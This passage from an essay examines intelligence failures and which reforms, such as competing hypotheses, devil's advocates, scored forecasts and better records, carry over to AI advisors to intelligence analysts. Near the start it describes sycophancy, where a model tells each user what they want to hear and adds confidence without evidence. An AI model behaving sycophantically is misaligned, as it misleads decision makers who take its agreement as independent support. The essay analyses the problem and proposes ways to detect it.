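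The wording of a question can reveal what the user suspects. An analyst who asks "which of these items could be used in a nuclear weapon?" invites a different answer from one who asks "what is this cargo for?" Nobody has published the analyst's question about the Chinese ship, so it's impossible to say whether sycophancy contributed to that mistake.

Like political pressure on analysts, sycophancy in an AI model can give the person asking for advice an answer closer to what they want to hear, which they may mistake for independent support. Training that rewards the answers people prefer can make a model sycophantic.

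Political pressure usually comes from above and pushes everyone in the same direction, whereas a sycophantic model pushes each user further towards their own view. In a divided agency, it could make disagreements worse. In an agency where everyone shares a governing assumption, it could have much the same effect as political pressure, without any leader applying it. It could also influence the analysis earlier, while a junior analyst is still drafting. If a supervisor then asks a similar model to check the draft and mentions finding it convincing, the model's answer may add confidence but little evidence.

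Political pressure and sycophancy also leave different evidence. An analyst who gave in to pressure may remember having doubts and tell an inquiry about them, as some did after the Iraq war. A model's later explanation of why it agreed is much less useful, because it may be just as sycophantic. But researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing only the opinion that the user expresses, and measure how often the answer changes. An inquiry cannot test analysts this way, because it cannot repeat the autumn of 2002 with a president who did not want a war. Sycophancy should therefore be much easier to detect than political pressure, provided that an agency looks for it.

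### Judgement under time pressure

Faster tools may also change what analysts consider good work. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay in the CIA's journal, that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable conclusions gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to maintain. Edmondson thinks nobody intends this and that it rarely causes an immediate error. That would make it hard to notice.

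Edmondson calls this a selection effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the evidence settles only half of the questions an agency receives. The agency's platform distributes 90 per cent of the assessments with a clear answer but only 30 per cent of those that conclude the evidence is unclear. Three-quarters of the distributed assessments will then have a clear answer. New analysts who learn from them, or a model fine-tuned on them, will overestimate how often the evidence is enough, even if every assessment is correct.

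Speeding up one part of an agency's work can also expose weaknesses in another. The Cipher Brief calls this risk "asynchronous modernization". Before the Iran war, an American military system could produce a new list of targets within minutes, but the military's official target database still depended on people entering changes by hand, and the analyst's note about Minab had been pending for almost seven years.

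Speed can also distract leaders from the purpose of the advice. Feldstein told O'Connor that AI targeting systems are mainly meant to produce as many valuable targets as possible. They do not address whether striking more targets leads to victory, and Feldstein thinks leaders have confused striking more targets with winning. In July, the head of Central Command reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Four months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was still effectively closed.

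## Which remedies from intelligence reform carry over to AI advisors?

Inquiries into the 1973 war, the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq estimate all led to reforms meant to correct intelligence agencies' blind spots. Governments adopted most of these reforms because they sounded sensible, but tested few of them and did not always adopt them fully. According to Roll's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel*, repeated reviews of Israel's defence institutions brought only partial change because the institutions resisted and senior politicians did not insist.

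### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer of the CIA devised analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates each cell from −2 (the evidence strongly contradicts the hypothesis) to +2 (it fits well). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

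Here is a small example for Egypt in early October 1973, with invented ratings:

| Evidence | Exercise | War to defeat Israel | Limited war for political gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt has announced an exercise | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| More forces are at the front than ever before | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier mobilisations ended quietly | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| The air force is too weak to strike deep inside Israel | 0 | −2 | 0 |
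| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | −2 | 0 |

With only the first two hypotheses, the table favours an exercise, which was the official Israeli view. Adding the third, a limited war, changes the answer because such a war did not require a strong air force. The benefit comes from thinking of the third hypothesis, which the arithmetic does not supply.

The arithmetic also has faults. A score of zero means that no evidence contradicts the hypothesis, but many far-fetched hypotheses would also score zero. The score doesn't include the base rate. Each row counts separately, so an analyst who gave every report its own row would have counted Curveball almost 100 times.

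*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, learned the method in a half-day session and had to use it. The others could work as they liked. All had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts such as his age and the languages he spoke. The analysts knew how common each fact was in each tribe and how large the tribes were, so the researchers could calculate the right answer.

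| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how much the conclusion depended on key facts | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes (the base rates) | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but not more accurate, and it seems to have distracted them from the base rates. Simple arithmetic helped more. The probabilities they gave the tribes added up to 177 per cent on average with ACH and 154 per cent without it. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to total 100 per cent reduced the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted numbers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 per cent.

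Other tests of ACH were smaller or more artificial. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience as analysts. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier evaluations also assumed the evidence was perfectly accurate. The tribe puzzle supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of a missing one.

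Hanauer and Connell are more hopeful in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024). They argue that training in such techniques would have helped Israeli analysts question their view of Hamas, and they cite a RAND finding that reports using them covered a wider range of outcomes. The finding partly supports the extra column, though a report can cover more outcomes without being right more often.

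An AI advisor could fill in such a table in seconds and suggest more columns than a tired analyst would. Ordinary software could make the probabilities add up, include the base rate and put all the reports from one source in one row. The ratings are the weak point. A model that had learned the 1973 conception might give every kind of Egyptian war a −2 because of the weak air force, and the table would make that assumption look like a calculated result. Researchers could test this as they tested the analysts, by asking copies of a model questions with known answers and giving some copies the table and others only the evidence.

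### Devil's advocates and red teams

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe it is wrong. Israeli military intelligence created a unit to do this in 1974, as an inquiry had recommended, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*. By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, Hanauer and Connell write.

The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head nevertheless challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred four times in the weeks before the attack, in notes to military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September and at two meetings. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel's relations with Saudi Arabia were improving and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. At about the same time, the commander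 of Unit 8200 circulated a letter warning that the error of 1973 could recur, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024).

Neither warning changed the official view. The advocate's case, as reported, gave a motive but no date or plan. Dahl found that such general warnings seldom lead to action. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have persuaded the leaders.

People may also discount a devil's advocate because disagreeing is the advocate's job. If an advocate objects to 90 per cent of both sound and mistaken assessments, a leader learns nothing from an objection. If the advocate instead objects to 20 per cent of sound assessments and 60 per cent of mistaken ones, each objection should triple the odds that the assessment is wrong. A leader can tell these advocates apart only by knowing how their earlier objections turned out.

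A red team plays the adversary instead of criticising the analysis. Israeli officers dismissed the captured Jericho Wall plan as beyond Hamas's abilities. Hanauer and Connell suggest that the officers could have tested this by playing out the plan.

The CIA set up its Red Cell just after the attacks of September 2001 to write deliberately unconventional analysis. The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), co-written by one of the cell's first chiefs, argues that the United States can no longer wait to be surprised. The cell's papers were meant to provoke thought, so it would be better to judge the cell by whether readers went on to ask for different evidence. Counting how many of the papers came true would be unfair.

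An AI devil's advocate would be inexpensive and could object without risking a career. But a language model will argue almost any side on request, so its ability to produce a good objection is not evidence that an assessment is wrong. If the advocate is a copy of the advisor, it may also share the advisor's assumptions. In the forecasting research described earlier, discussion between different models improved forecasts, but discussion between copies did not. An agency could test whether an AI advocate helps by attaching its objections to a random half of draft assessments and later scoring both halves. It should count sound assessments that the objections made worse as well as bad ones that they improved.

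### Rival assessments

In 1973 only one body evaluated intelligence for the Israeli government. After that year's war, Israel's agencies competed to challenge one another's assumptions, according to Bar's *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025). Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, thinks this improved assessments, although much of the competition may have been for politicians' attention. It did not help with Gaza in 2023, when two of the three main agencies were providing little analysis of threats from there, according to Hanauer and Connell.

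A second agency is useful only if it reaches its own view. Bar writes that in 1973 American intelligence accepted the Israeli judgement that Egypt was holding an exercise and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like confirmation. The same could happen with AI advisors if one agency's model learned from reports drafted by another's. With the error correlations measured so far, a panel of many models is equivalent to only two or three separate opinions under the independence formula. Giving the teams different evidence should therefore help more than buying their models from different companies.

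Rivals can also introduce new errors. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, called Team B, reassess Soviet military aims using the agency's secret files. The panel was more alarmed than the agency's analysts, and many of its claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. If the CIA had simply adopted the panel's view, it would have replaced its own bias with the panel's.

Some reforms bring teams closer together, which has the opposite risk. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes how Israeli military intelligence reorganised its analysts into nine teams and gave the team heads authority over collection as well as analysis. The reform was meant to match collection to what analysts needed, so that they would overlook less. But analysts who share a governing assumption will ask for evidence in the places where that assumption leads them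 to expect it. Bar calls this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching only where there is light.

### Written standards

After the Iraq estimate, Congress required American intelligence agencies to follow proper analytic methods. The resulting rules, issued in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives, among other things.

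American intelligence agencies now tie phrases about likelihood to percentages, partly to prevent misunderstandings. In 1961, American military planners thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he took that as encouraging. Hanauer and Connell write that the Israeli sentries and analysts who warned about Hamas had no common scale. Some reported only what they saw while others predicted an invasion, which made it easy to dismiss each report as weak or alarmist.

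There is less evidence that the standards make analysts right more often. McMahon (2024) reports in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that scholars and practitioners value the standards, but notes that following them is different from performing well. An agency's analysts could follow all of them and still share a mistaken assumption about an adversary.

McMahon, a senior American intelligence analyst, worked out what an AI tool would need to do to meet two of the standards. It would have to cite and quote its sources so that an analyst could check them, and avoid adding its own interpretation to the facts. For example, if a surveillance team saw a suspect drive through stop lights and go the wrong way up a one-way street, a summary that mentioned only "evasive" driving would replace the observation with a judgement. The tool would also have to offer plausible alternatives and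 explain why each was less convincing. McMahon proposed testing this on a sample set of documents but reported no results.

Citations are the easiest part to check, because software can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the source. That check could have exposed the mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo earlier if the chatbot had been required to quote the manifest. It would not have helped with the school at Minab, because a model could have quoted the outdated database entry accurately.

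McMahon would also amend the directive to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain it. Schlickenmaier wants a broader change, arguing in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that agencies risk becoming obsolete if they do not rethink their methods for generative AI. McMahon's rule would make responsibility clear, but people in the Wharton study mostly adopted AI's faulty answers without noticing the errors. An analyst could satisfy the rule by writing a good explanation for a judgement that came from the AI.

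### Scored forecasts

An agency can also ask analysts for numerical probabilities and later check them against events. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not do this, so they do not know how accurate they are or which biases they have. Scoring forecasts is practical on a large scale, as *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) shows with a two-year tournament that scored more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people.

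Scoring written reports afterwards is much harder. One study found that an American intelligence prediction market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. But five outside analysts had to guess the probabilities the reports implied, after giving their own forecasts. Mandel (2019) disputes the study's conclusion.

The Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit offers a better test because its analysts recorded probabilities in internal drafts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. Of these, 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent. Their AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for conflict forecasts, was 0.94. The forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best experts in an earlier study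 of political forecasting.

Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that used vague words such as "could" and forecasts with unclear outcomes. When either group was added back as uncertain cases, the score was somewhat worse but still good. So the surprises described earlier are a poor guide to analysts' everyday work, and a model that learned from such records would learn much that was right.

The study says much less about rare failures. Its main score, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The analysts scored 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Someone who knew only the overall rate p at which the events happened, and gave it as every forecast, would have scored

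p(1 − p) = 0.240

which means that p was about 40 or 60 per cent. The typical forecast was therefore about something that could easily have gone either way, not a once-in-a-generation attack.

A missed war would also hardly affect the score. If an analyst gave a war a 10 per cent chance and it happened, the penalty would be 0.81 instead of 0.01, which would raise the average over 1,514 forecasts by about 0.0005. An attack that nobody thought of would not affect the score at all, because analysts wrote the forecasts themselves.

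A correction that makes forecasts more accurate on average can still remove a warning. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, so Mandel and Barnes tried making their forecasts more extreme. This reduced the average gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but it also changed every 10 per cent forecast to zero. One of the unit's real forecasts gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. After the correction, a government that should prepare for war whenever the chance is above 1 per cent would have had no reason to prepare. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the adjustment without studying their own forecasts. Even within one agency, the adjustment should be applied with the same caution to forecasts of rare, very harmful events.

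Of these reforms, scoring forecasts carries over to AI most easily. A model can give probabilities for thousands of questions, and tournaments already score these forecasts. An agency should score the rare and dangerous questions separately, much as worst-group training measures a model's error on each group separately. Because there are so few of these questions, the agency should expect their scores to remain uncertain for years.

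### A test for an inherited blind spot

None of these reforms would show whether an AI advisor had inherited an error from an agency's records. The following design is a proposal, not something researchers have already tried:

1. Choose a failure with open records and a reliable account of what happened, such as Pearl Harbor.
2. Freeze the records at an earlier date, such as 1 December 1941, and remove any notes that people added later.
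3. Start with a time-locked model, to avoid lookahead bias, and make two advisors from it. Give one the agency's records and the other a similar amount of outside material from the same period, such as foreign newspapers.
4. Ask both the question that decision makers faced and require probabilities. For Pearl Harbor, ask where Japan might attack, without naming Hawaii.
5. Repeat this for matched cases in which a similar alarm proved false. In June 1940, for instance, the army in Hawaii went on alert against a possible raid that never came.
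6. Compare the advisors' misses, false alarms and stated confidence.

The false alarms matter because an advisor that always predicts an attack will never miss one. Suppose the advisor with the agency's records gives a 3 per cent chance of attack both before real attacks and before false alarms, while the outside advisor gives 30 per cent before real attacks and 10 per cent before false alarms. The outside advisor's odds are about 3.9 times as high before real attacks, so it can partly tell the two apart. If it gave 30 per cent in both cases, it would be no better at telling them apart than the first advisor, even though its estimates were higher.

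| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the advisor with the agency's records misses the attacks, and the outside one distinguishes them from false alarms | The agency's records are misleading or incomplete |
| Both miss the attacks | The evidence did not exist, outsiders shared the assumption, or the model is too weak |
| The outside advisor warns every time | It is more easily alarmed, not better |
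| The advisor with the agency's records warns of the attacks but not the false alarms | The records held usable signals, and the agency's error did not carry over |

The first result could mean that the agency's judgements misled the advisor, or that the outside sources contained facts the agency lacked. Giving a third advisor the agency's raw reports without the analysts' conclusions could help separate these explanations. If it did better than the advisor with the full records, the analysts' conclusions misled that advisor, and it inherited the agency's blind spot. If it did no better, the problem is more likely that the agency failed to collect the necessary facts.

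Dennis Gleeson, a former CIA official, suggests a similar comparison in the CIA's journal, though for a different purpose. He would query one AI model on an agency's data before and after people have cleaned and enriched them. In a test of blind spots, it would matter who did the cleaning, because someone who shared the governing assumption might remove the contrary reports as noise.

The main limit is the small number of cases. If two advisors are equally good and exactly one of them misses each attack, the chance that the agency's advisor misses every time is 1 in 16 over four attacks and 1 in 32 over five. Only four of the five surprises examined earlier were missed threats, so even if the agency's advisor missed all four and the other missed none, the result would be at most suggestive. Asking the same question a thousand times would show how consistent an advisor's answers are, but it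 would not increase the number of cases.

Ordinary forecasts could supply more cases. About 90 times, the Canadian analysts gave an event a probability above 50 per cent and it didn't happen, or below 50 per cent and it did. Researchers could train an advisor on such a unit's earlier reports and see whether it repeated the unit's later mistakes more often than an outside advisor did. This would test whether the advisor inherits the unit's errors in routine work, but the results may differ for forecasts made before a surprise attack.

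Hindsight would also tend to lead researchers to pick famous failures and the false alarms that now seem to resemble them. They could reduce this bias by deciding in advance to include, for example, every large mobilisation by one country over 20 years, although most sets chosen this way would contain no attack. Some "false" alarms may also have prevented an attack, as Israel's might have in the spring of 1973.

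Finally, outsiders can use only files that governments have released, and the most secret State Department cables were the most likely to be missing. An agency could run the test on its complete files and publish only the scores.

### Better records

Agencies do not have to wait for such a test to keep records that are less likely to mislead. An entry from October 1973 might have looked like this, with an invented last line:

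| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | More Egyptian forces along the front than ever before |
| Judgement | An exercise; the probability of war is low |
| Assumption | Egypt will not fight without the air power to strike deep inside Israel |
| Dissent | Lieutenant Siman-Tov, 1 and 3 October: Egypt is preparing for war |
| Not looked at | Additional collection measures, available but unused |
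| What would change the judgement | Signs of a plan for a limited war |

Separating observations from judgements would let an agency train or query a model on the observations alone. Each entry should also identify its original source and include any later correction, such as the notice that one of the Iraq sources was a fabricator.

Logging what nobody looked at is less familiar and probably more valuable. After Hamas fired thousands of rockets in 2021, Israel shifted its intelligence effort to rockets and stopped collecting information about Hamas fighters. Hanauer and Connell report that the army's Gaza Division had only three people left studying Hamas's ground forces. An AI advisor searching the files in 2023 might have inferred from the shortage of recent reports that those forces were quiet. A log would have shown that hardly anyone was watching them. It would also supply the search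 rates that statisticians need to correct for selective labels.

Dissent is harder to preserve because some of it never reaches the files. Hanauer and Connell describe a commander who threatened a border sentry with court-martial for continuing to report "nonsense". A dissent form will not help a sentry who is afraid to fill it in. Keeping Siman-Tov's papers beside the official judgement would have helped, because a later reader or a search program could have found both.

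Gleeson wants agencies to record how their judgements developed and to train AI on analysts' reports and talks. He also suggests that a system could weight documents partly by whether analysts open, tag and use them. The record would be useful because it could show when a hypothesis about Iraq became a presumption. The weighting is riskier because analysts who expected an exercise would have opened and filed more reports about exercises. A system that learned from their habits would give less weight to the evidence they overlooked, without detecting the error.

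All this takes time, and analysts may write fewer candid doubts if they expect an inquiry to read them. An agency could start with the judgements its war plans depend on, such as Israel's promise of enough warning to call up the reserves.

### The cost of false alarms

Most of these remedies will produce more warnings, and most of the extra warnings will be false. Leaving aside any effect on how leaders treat later warnings, a remedy is worthwhile if

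extra attacks caught × harm avoided per attack > extra false alarms × cost of each

Suppose a rival mobilises 100 times and attacks after four of those mobilisations. An agency's current system warns of two of the attacks. Adding an AI devil's advocate catches one more attack but also raises 20 more false alarms. The addition is worthwhile if a surprise attack does more than 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easy to believe if the attack starts a war.

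A more sensitive warning system can make the country less safe through its effect on leaders. If they used to act on every warning but now ignore half of them, the agency will catch three attacks but leaders will respond to only one and a half on average, fewer than before.

An agency can avoid much of this by matching its response to the strength of the warning. A weak warning should lead to something cheap, such as an extra photograph or a fresh reading of the files, and only a confirmed one should lead to calling up the reserves. If a check costs a hundredth as much as a mobilisation, checking 20 false alarms costs a fifth as much as mobilising once. In 1962, CIA analysts responded to two doubtful convoy sightings by asking for photographs of San Cristóbal.

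Israel's chief of staff ordered a similar check on 7 October 2023, a few hours before the attack. His staff woke him at 3.30 a.m., and he told military intelligence to review its information while doubting that Hamas wanted to avoid war. Hanauer and Connell know of no earlier request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. Such a review would have taken little effort in September, when the devil's advocate was asking for one. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond later said that one hour's warning would have been enough to get his soldiers into position.
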